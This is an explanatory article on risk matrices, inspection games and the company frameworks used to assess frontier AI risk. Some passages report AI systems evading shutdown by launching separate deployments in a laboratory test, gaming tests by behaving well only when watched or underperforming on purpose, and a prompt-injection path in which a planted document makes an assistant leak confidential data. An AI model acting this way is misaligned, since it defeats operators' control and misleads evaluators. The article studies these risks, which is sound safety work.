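# Risk matrices and game-theoretic models in the analysis of frontier AI risk

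## Risk matrices and game models in outline

A risk matrix is a table that rates a hazard by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A game-theoretic model is a mathematical description of a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Safety engineers developed risk matrices to deal with accidents, while game models came from economists, and later arms-control analysts, who were studying rivals and rule-breakers. Analysts now apply both to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

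### Likelihood, severity and the matrix

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a wet floor or an AI system's ability to help with a cyberattack. Likelihood is the chance that the hazard leads to harm over a stated period, such as a year. Severity is the size of that harm, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Definitions of risk differ in how closely they follow these two quantities. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The more general ISO 31000 defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

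When analysts have numbers for both probability and harm, they can calculate an expected loss by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its harm and adding the results. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and a 1% chance of causing a $50 million loss. The expected loss is 0.10 × $1 million + 0.01 × $50 million, or $600,000 a year, of which $500,000 comes from the rarer outcome.

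Often nobody has numbers that good. With a risk matrix, an analyst only has to sort likelihood and severity into a few bands each, and then reads a risk level from the cell where the two bands meet. Take a hospital that gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) access to its patient records. The agent might delete them by mistake. Staff put the chance at about 5% a year and the cost at about $20 million, which places the hazard in the middle cell of this invented matrix:

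| Likelihood in a year | Minor harm (under $1 million) | Serious harm ($1 million to $100 million) | Extreme harm (over $100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium (agent deletes hospital records) | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The expected loss here is $1 million a year. A hazard with a 9% chance of a $90 million loss would fall in the same cell, though its expected loss is eight times as large. Critics have found this and other faults in such tables.

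The risk matrix comes from military safety engineering. The US Department of Defense issued its first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. Its 1977 replacement, *MIL-STD-882A System Safety Program Requirements*, had four categories of severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and six levels of probability, from frequent to impossible. These were meant only to set priorities for fixing the hazards that designers had not managed to remove. Early in a design, engineers could sort hazards by severity alone, since they could seldom put a number on probability at that stage. A 1984 revision set the two scales out as a table, and other industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity, adopted it.

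The matrix in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) has four columns for severity, five rows for probability and an extra row for hazards that engineers have eliminated. An improbable catastrophic mishap is rated Medium, and so is a frequent negligible one. A representative of the system's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The matrix helps engineers to screen out hazards that need little further work and to rank the rest, and it gives managers and officials a shorthand for discussing the ranking. Where representative data on frequency exist, the Department of Defense generally prefers them to verbal descriptions.

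The top severity category in the 2012 standard starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million and has no upper limit, so a fatal fall and a pandemic would receive the same severity rating. This is tolerable for aircraft and munitions but poorly suited to hazards whose worst outcomes could be many thousands of times worse than their ordinary ones.

### Accidents and attacks

The military standard defines mishaps as unintentional. This restriction matters because the likelihood of deliberate harm can depend on how attackers respond to defences. A sea wall keeps out some floods without changing how often storms come, whereas a bank that buys a better safe may lead robbers to target another bank nearby.

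Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how attackers' reactions to a probability estimate can affect its accuracy. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. They might avoid the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look unlikely to work. If they carry out the middle one instead, the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Other attackers might have no idea what will work and pick whatever the defender's experts rate most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking comes true, even a random one.

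Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success, plan B has a 60% chance, and success with either kills one million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. If the attacker must choose based on the current odds, plan B is the obvious choice. Guarding heavily against B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leaves 120,000.

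If the attacker can now find out in advance whether plan B would work, it uses B in the 60% of cases where it would and falls back on plan A in the other 40%. Guarding only against B then leaves 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leaves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000. Splitting is now the better defence because the attacker has this information before choosing, even though the defender's knowledge of the two plans hasn't changed.

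Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had argued that probability judgments about terrorists depend on the assessor's knowledge just as those about earthquakes or machinery do, and that expected loss is therefore a useful first indicator in both cases. This is partly right. An expert can think about what attackers want, and Brown and Cox accept that the conventional calculation leads to the right decision when no research the attacker could do would change the attacker's choice. But they argue that the probability must be derived from an account of how the attacker decides. A likelihood band entered directly into a table may not be based on one. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* makes a related criticism of a 2006 US government assessment. That assessment relied on event trees, the branching diagrams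 engineers use to trace a fault through a plant, which are insufficient on their own for terrorism because it involves intelligent adversaries.

### An inspection game

Game theory is one way to give that account. The players are the parties who make choices. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and a payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for that player.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates the terms with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. An inspector decides whether to check a passenger, and the passenger decides whether to pay the fare, neither knowing what the other will do. Avenhaus uses symbols. With round figures in their place (a fare of €4, a fine of €40 and a cost of €2 per check) the payoffs in euros are these, the inspector's first:

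| | Passenger pays | Passenger evades |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | 2, −4 | 38, −40 |
| Inspector does not check | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

No cell in this table is stable. If the inspector never checks, the passenger does best by evading. Once passengers evade, checks become profitable, but once the inspector checks everyone, passengers pay and the checks waste money. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. This game has none if each player must choose a single action, but it has one in mixed strategies, which are plans for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities.

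In equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain from switching. If the inspector checks a share *p* of passengers, evasion costs €40*p* on average, which equals the €4 fare when *p* = 4/40, or 10%. If a share *v* of passengers evade, a check brings in €40*v* in fines on average, which covers its €2 cost when *v* = 2/40, or 5%.

The rate of evasion depends on the cost of a check and the size of the fine, not on the fare. If checks became half as expensive, evasion would fall to 2.5% and the inspector would check as often as before. The example also shows how a fixed likelihood can mislead. A manager might see that only 5% of passengers evade, rate the problem as small and cut the checks to 8%. If the model is right, everybody would then stop paying.

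The model gives an exact answer, but how well that answer fits reality depends on whether the analyst has the payoffs and the information right. Avenhaus reports that the actual figures for Munich roughly satisfied the equilibrium formula. However, the model also implies that fines should just cover the cost of the checks, and in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors in time and that passengers vary a good deal in how often and when they travel, neither of which the two-by-two table includes.

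So far the players have chosen at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the others see the commitment before responding. Suppose the inspector credibly announces that it will check a random 10% of passengers (in practice slightly more). Passengers then gain nothing by evading the fare, and they all pay. The inspector's average payoff is 4 − 0.1 × 2 = €3.80 per passenger, which is no better than in the equilibrium above, where fines made up for the lost fares.

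Commitment becomes valuable when a violation does harm that no fine repays. Suppose each evasion also did €20 of damage, whether or not the inspector caught it. When the players choose at the same time, this doesn't change either player's behavior, because a check does not undo the damage. Evasion stays at 5%, and the inspector's average falls by €1, to €2.80. If the inspector commits to the announced policy, nobody evades and the average stays at €3.80.

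Arms control is closer to this second case, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious studies of inspection games in the early 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover, and a state that might divert nuclear material in any period. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the state acts legally as long as any visits remain. Security games apply the same idea of commitment to a defender who has too few guards to cover many targets.

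### The hazards and the people who decide

The hazards at issue for frontier AI are help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers all three, along with other risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

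Biological misuse and cyberattacks using AI are no longer remote possibilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that several developers report that their own tests cannot rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that some report the same for cyberattacks. It also notes Anthropic's account of how attackers used its model in 2025 for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. None of this evidence gives a likelihood, because a developer who cannot rule out a high risk has not estimated that risk.

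Part of the reason is that the harm depends on what people do. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) treat an AI capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, since harm arises only when a willing attacker uses it against a weak target. Attackers decide whether to strike, where, and with which tools. They can study a model's safeguards first and may switch to a different model if the safeguards are good. Developers, competing with one another, decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it, which safeguards to add and when to release it.

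Loss of control fits this picture less neatly. It resembles an accident in having no outside attacker, but Jackson and colleagues include scenarios in which a system purposefully evades its safeguards. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test is much like a fare dodger who has recognised the inspector. People deciding whether to build or release a frontier system, and under what safeguards, need to know how much they can learn from a risk matrix and how much from a game model.

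## How a risk matrix is built for frontier AI

Anyone assessing a frontier AI system must first find its hazards, whereas the hospital in the earlier example had one obvious hazard to place in its table. A system that can write software, explain laboratory methods and give advice has more hazards than anyone can list. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give the fullest published procedure for completing a risk matrix for such a system. They developed it at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a US nonprofit project, and turned it into a spreadsheet workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

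Wisakanto and colleagues start from probabilistic risk assessment, which came to prominence in the Apollo space programme and which engineers still use for nuclear plants. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate each sequence's probability, largely from the known failure rates of the plant's parts. Nobody can do the same for a neural network, because it has no separable parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with each round of training, and it may cause harm in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues still trace sequences of events, but they rely on assessors' judgment for most of the probabilities, with test results as evidence where they exist.

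### Finding the hazards

Assessors begin with a taxonomy that works as a checklist with four main headings. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning or writing code. Domain knowledge is the information it has on risky subjects such as biology or cybersecurity. Affordances are the inputs, tools and access that let it act, such as an internet connection. Impact domains are what can be harmed: individuals, society and the biosphere. Each heading branches into groups, then single aspects of the system, and finally hazards.

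The listed hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can adapt entries from catalogues in other fields. For instance, they might turn "phishing", from a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, into a scenario in which a model uses its knowledge of psychology to write deceptive emails to chosen victims.

For each aspect, assessors hold everything else fixed and ask what would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. In deeper assessments, they also consider combinations of aspects. A system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might plan an attack that it could not plan without all three.

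The checklist is meant to stop assessors from returning to the same few well-known risks. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the analysis will be less deep as a result, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to look for harm from both competence and failure. Traditional engineering assessments focus mostly on parts that break, and common measures of AI quality, such as accuracy and robustness, also detect mistakes. But a model that writes working malware for a criminal has succeeded at something other people do not want, which these measures would not count as a mistake. Such harms are harder to find by testing because no specification lists every dangerous success. The researchers expect them to be larger than the harms from failure, but they have no data to support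 this forecast.

The workbook has examples of harm from competence and harm from incompetence at every level of severity. For reasoning ability, a mild case of harm from competence is a new kind of scam that criminals use only a few times, stealing about $20 million. A more severe case of harm from incompetence is a system whose faulty picture of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant. The two can occur together, as when a system plans very well but does not understand the side effects of its plans.

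### From capability to harm

The next step is to trace how a hazard could lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant answers questions from a store of documents and can add new ones. An attacker gets the assistant to add a document containing hidden instructions. When an ordinary question later leads the assistant to retrieve that document, it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider.

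Assessors can trace this path forwards, by starting from the assistant's ability to take in documents and asking what might follow, or backwards, by starting from the leak of confidential data and asking what would have to happen first. The two methods complement each other, because forward tracing can produce long chains that never reach a serious harm, while backward tracing stays close to real harms but may miss those that nobody has yet imagined.

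Assessors can also consider how a harm grows as it spreads. A diagnostic system biased against one group of patients does limited damage in a single hospital, but if many hospitals adopt similar systems, patients in that group get worse care wherever they go.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses this part of the method without the matrix. Chin applies the tracing of pathways and the distinction between competence and incompetence to six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin uses the diagrams to find places where a safeguard could break the chain, but does not try to give the steps the rough numbers that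 a matrix would need at minimum.

### The scales and the table

Wisakanto and colleagues rate severity on six levels, defined by deaths and several other kinds of damage. The death thresholds are 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million. They give a plane crash as the example for level 2 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as one of the examples for level 3.

Wisakanto and colleagues derive the thresholds from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They start from 21 and multiply by the next number in the sequence each time, so 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with rounding. The factor between thresholds therefore grows with each level, from 35 at level 2 (20 to 700 deaths) to about 140 at level 5 (3.5 million to 500 million deaths). They chose this growth to reflect how harm from AI might cascade from a local incident to a global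 one.

Assessors rate likelihood on nine levels, from 0 to 8, over a period they fix at the start, such as one year or five. Level 8 covers anything with at least a 1 in 10 chance, and each level below it covers a range ten times less likely, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0, for chances below 1 in a trillion, always produces a risk level of 0. The workbook illustrates the levels with comparisons such as rolling a six (level 8), a natural pregnancy with triplets (level 5) and being struck by lightning in a given year (level 2).

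The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9. These are five of the nine rows, with severity shown by deaths alone:

| Likelihood | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Level 6: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Level 5: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
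| Level 4: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Level 2: 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In this matrix, a very unlikely catastrophe can rank above a fairly likely accident. A 1 in 5 million chance of 600 million deaths gets level 6, while a 1 in 200 chance of 1,000 deaths gets level 5. This improves on the military standard, whose top category starts at a single death.

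The risk levels still do not measure expected loss. Moving up one likelihood level makes the harm ten times as likely, and moving one column to the right makes it between 20 and about 140 times as deadly, but either move usually raises the risk level by only one. Like other risk matrices, this one can give the same level to hazards with very different expected losses (range compression) or give a higher level to the hazard with the smaller expected loss (rank reversal).

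Wisakanto and colleagues give several reasons for using wide bands instead of single probabilities. Frontier AI has no long record of catastrophes from which to calculate frequencies, so a figure such as 0.037% would be more precise than the evidence allows. Assessors can defend a choice between "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100" more easily than an exact number. The width of the band also shows the uncertainty, so assessors don't need a separate margin of error, which saves a lot of work when they have dozens of scenarios to rate.

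The last of these reasons is the weakest. A likelihood band is a factor of ten wide however good the evidence is, but an expert's uncertainty about a new type of attack could easily cover three or four bands. Assessors can record that uncertainty in their notes, or enter several combinations of likelihood and severity for the same scenario, but the risk level does not show it. Wisakanto and colleagues list formal error bars as a subject for future research.

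### One scenario worked through

For scenarios of misuse, they suggest splitting the likelihood into steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability is misused, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if it is misused)

Suppose a team is assessing whether a model could help someone sabotage the safety systems of a chemical plant within a year. All the numbers in this example are invented. The team puts the chance that the model has the necessary capability at 0.5, because the test results are mixed. It puts the chance that somebody then misuses the capability at 0.02, and the chance that the attempt causes a deadly release at 0.05. The product is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is likelihood level 5. The team expects about 1,000 deaths from a release, which is severity level 3. In the table, this combination has a risk level of 4.

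An estimate near the middle of a band can be wrong by a factor of three without changing the risk level, but a small revision to an estimate near the edge can change it. If the other figures stay the same, the risk level is 4 for any chance of misuse between 0.4% and 4%. At 5%, the overall chance rises to 1 in 800 and the risk level to 5. If the team had expected 500 deaths instead of 1,000, the level would have been 3.

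The three probabilities also differ in how much evidence can support them. Tests bear directly on the first. If they show that the model lacks a skill the attack requires, assessors can justify a much lower figure. Tests also help assessors estimate whether a misuser could get past the safeguards. In an example from the paper, testers bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and assessors treat this as partial evidence for one step of the path, after checking how closely the test resembles real use. The third probability might come from engineering studies of the plant and records of similar accidents.

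The chance of misuse is much harder to justify, because it summarizes the decisions of everyone who might want to attack the plant. Brown and Cox call for an account of how attackers make those choices. Splitting the scenario into steps shows where that account belongs but does not provide it. If new safeguards only send attackers to a rival's model, the chance of misuse for this model falls below 0.02, but the plant is hardly any safer.

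### What the report card shows

A full assessment contains many such scenarios, which the workbook summarizes in a report card. The card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group of aspects, as well as the highest level overall. Team members first make their own estimates. If these differ widely, they compare their reasons and revise. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest remaining estimate.

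Wisakanto and colleagues prefer the maximum because an average would let many harmless scenarios hide one dangerous one. But a maximum ignores how many scenarios there are, so the result can depend on how finely a team divides them. Suppose the model in the invented example offered thirty independent ways to cause a disaster, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing about 1,000 people. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 1.5%. If assessors entered the thirty as a single scenario, the report card would show level 6, but if they entered them separately, it would show level 4.

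If five people make honest but imprecise estimates, the highest will usually be above the typical one, so when teams report their highest estimate, a larger team will tend to report more risk for the same system. Discussion reduces this effect but does not remove it. Erring on the high side may be sensible when the stakes are large, but it makes comparisons between systems less reliable unless the assessments were equally thorough. The workbook offers eleven levels of thoroughness and records which one the assessors chose and whether they worked alone or in a team.

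Two other outputs show some of what the maximum hides. A table counts the scenarios in each cell, so the thirty disasters would be visible, and a log records every scenario with its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, tells users to read the report card together with both. The card can also sort the results by the kind of damage to society, such as failures of infrastructure or public health.

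A completed assessment shows where a group of people found the most risk and how they reasoned. A risk level of 4 is their judgment, not a measurement. The log may be more useful than the level, because a reader who thinks an estimate of 0.02 is too low can change it and see whether the level changes.

The 2025 paper does not include a full assessment of a real model, but describes case studies as planned for publication. In 2025, the project's page for the spreadsheet, *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool*, also listed a detailed case study among its upcoming additions. The current version at the time was an early test release from November 2024. The evidence for the method so far is mainly comments from experts in other high-risk fields. They liked the tracing of paths in both directions and the recording of uncertainty, and they asked for exercises so that assessors could practise making estimates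 beforehand.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts from tests of models instead of estimated probabilities, and sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until the risk has come down. Wisakanto and colleagues' risk levels come with no such instructions, so each organisation has to decide how to respond to a 6 or a 7.

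Two thresholds separate the zones. The red line marks an outcome that the laboratory considers unacceptable, and the yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. To draw the lines, the laboratory considers the environment in which people will use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the threat possible. According to the laboratory's web page *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the threat comes from an outside attacker in cases of misuse and from the model's own tendency to undermine control in cases of loss of control.

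The 2025 report covers 18 models available by July of that year, and none crossed a red line. All were in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Some models trained to reason step by step were in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication, in which a system copies itself to other machines without human supervision. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and said that stronger claims would need more detailed study. The lab also tested whether groups of AI agents would cooperate in fraud but assigned no zone, because that risk depends on more than a single model's capability.

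*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates five of the seven risk areas and adds newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of its new tests, run on the earlier models, shows how environment, threat and capability combine. An AI agent runs as a service on a cluster of computers and is instructed to keep the service available, but an automatic process keeps shutting down copies of it. The agent can launch more copies in the same place, where the process will shut them down too, or escape by setting up a separate deployment.

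Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning mode, escaped in 70% of runs, more often than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20%, but launched more than three copies in 80% of runs and used more surplus resources than any other model. In Wisakanto and colleagues' terms, Claude's result points to harm from competence and Gemini's to harm from incompetence.

Somebody has to decide which zone these percentages fall in, such as whether a model that escapes in 20% of runs belongs in the yellow zone, or whether 70% is still acceptable. The overview table in the 2025 report gave a zone for nearly every test, while the one Liu and colleagues published in 2026 lists the tests without zones. The zone also depends on the situation the testers set up. In the laboratory's earlier experiments on self-replication, some models made fewer copies when resources were scarce, but a threat of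 shutdown could bring the behaviour back.

In their criticism of existing methods, Wisakanto and colleagues stress another limitation of tests. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the test may simply have been poor. Models can also underperform on purpose, which is why the laboratory tests for this behaviour. A green zone therefore means that these tests found no serious problem, and it does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model.

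The two designs can work together. In the chemical plant example, the laboratory's results on cyberattacks would be good evidence for estimating the probability that the capability exists (0.5), but they would not help estimate the probability of misuse (0.02).

### Would another team get the same answer?

No published study appears to have tested whether different assessors reach the same ratings with either tool. Such a test would be fairly simple to design. Several teams would independently rate the same model from the same evidence, and researchers would compare the results. Wisakanto and colleagues say their risk levels "may not be perfectly reproducible", especially for rare and unprecedented events, and suggest that the workbook's standard format would make later studies of consistency possible. Their procedure resolves differences within a team, but a second team might reach a different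 level after an equally careful discussion.

The Shanghai laboratory's results should be easier to reproduce because another laboratory could run the same automated tests and compare the scores. But two laboratories with identical scores could still put the same model in different zones if they drew the yellow line in different places.

Ziosi and colleagues cite both designs and observe that established risk methods still see limited use in frontier AI. If one team rates a model 4 and a second team rates another model 6, a company cannot tell whether the models differ or only the teams do without testing whether the teams' ratings agree.

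## What company frameworks and laws require

Most leading AI developers publish safety frameworks rather than ratings from a risk matrix. These frameworks are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, and they mostly set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The practice spread after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further measures. The companies could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most chose capability.

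### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how such thresholds work at the forum's member companies, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A developer first chooses a scenario, such as an attacker building a biological weapon, and works out which abilities a model would need to make it possible. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology. The developer then tests the model for those abilities. If the model has them, the developer must decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or train it further.

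In this procedure, developers account for severity mainly through their choice of scenario, and for likelihood at the last step, when they weigh the test results together with the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to cope. They seldom quantify severity or likelihood. Jackson and colleagues argue that capability tests alone cannot show how large a risk is or whether the safeguards are proportionate to it.

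The thresholds can also be vague. Several frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the increase in an attacker's reach, speed or chance of success due to AI help. A model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 has doubled that chance. Whether that is meaningful depends on how many novices there are and how many people the weapon would kill.

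### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what companies have promised. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

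The criteria have different weights, but the four areas count equally. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, for example, is the average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
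| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision in any framework for each criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. This area covers how much risk a company will accept and how it checks that it has stayed within that limit.

None of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, Meta and Magic each scored 10% on this criterion. OpenAI, for instance, states how much harm counts as severe but not what probability of that harm it would accept. No company described a process for setting its tolerance, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users bypass them.

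In other industries, regulators do state such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from aviation and nuclear power, which the table sets beside two of the companies' definitions:

| Source of the limit | Harm | Highest acceptable likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
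| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| US aviation regulator | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable") |

Cohere's framework comes closest to the language of a risk matrix, rating the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. It scored highest on prioritizing risks but lowest overall. Rating likelihood and severity evidently does not make up for missing tests, safeguards and lines of responsibility.

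The exact scores deserve some caution. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their procedures were good. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying model report, although its framework promised to share test results. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the criteria come from an earlier paper by a group that included three of the study's authors. Raters using other criteria reach different rankings. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while the two score almost the same here.

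The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings because it does not depend on the weights and anyone can check it against the frameworks. However, the study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds for two reasons. Developers of frontier AI lack the failure records that nuclear engineers have, so their numerical risk estimates mostly come from asking experts. The frameworks must also cover abilities that no model has yet, and an "if-then" commitment lets a developer prepare for them without paying for safeguards years too early or noticing the need too late.

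This is a good argument for using capability thresholds as triggers but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable risk unstated, because once a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough.

That judgment also needs a baseline, and the forum considers how to choose one an open problem. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or with the tools people already have. A fixed baseline is consistent but may hold a careful company back while its rivals go ahead. With a moving baseline, many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1%, and each developer may add up to 0.3 percentage points. If five developers in turn add 0.2 points each, they all stay within the limit, but the chance doubles to 2%.

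Company frameworks differ in how they account for existing tools and other developers. Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools could not already produce. Google said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without comparable protection, but only if it confirmed that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change, and remained more protective than the rival. Under rules like these, the safeguards on one company's model can depend on another company's decisions, which capability tests do not measure.

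### Explicit risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose that companies define risk thresholds and use them mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

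Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts believe that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI, or about 0.1% in total. The limit would then allow AI to double each group's chance to 0.02%, and the capability threshold should be set at the level of ability that would give them this much help. But if there are actually 50 such groups, the same limit allows each group's chance to rise only to 0.012%, so the threshold should be much lower.

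The alternative is to use risk thresholds directly, by estimating the risk from each model and comparing the estimate with the limit before every major decision. This is more common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages. A limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It also makes the company more likely to act on its risk estimates and to spend its safety budget consistently across different hazards. Finally, it leaves the company free to replace a safeguard with a better one, which a rule that names specific safeguards might not.

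Their main objection to direct use is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict limit would also reward a company for producing low estimates. Setting the limit is also hard, because somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. These decisions are harder for a general-purpose system because it has so many good and bad uses.

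They conclude that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several, giving the estimates more weight as they improve. They also argue that regulators should eventually set the limits, because a private company has little standing to decide how much danger the public must accept.

Unreliable estimates still cause problems when companies use them only to set capability thresholds. In the invented example, a mistake about the number of groups puts the threshold in the wrong place, and the error carries through to every later decision. The advantage of the indirect method is that analysts make the estimate before anyone has a particular model to defend, and others have time to challenge it.

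*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates of likelihood and severity a larger role. The proposal came out of a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Developers would sort AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", with safeguards specified in advance for each tier. In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

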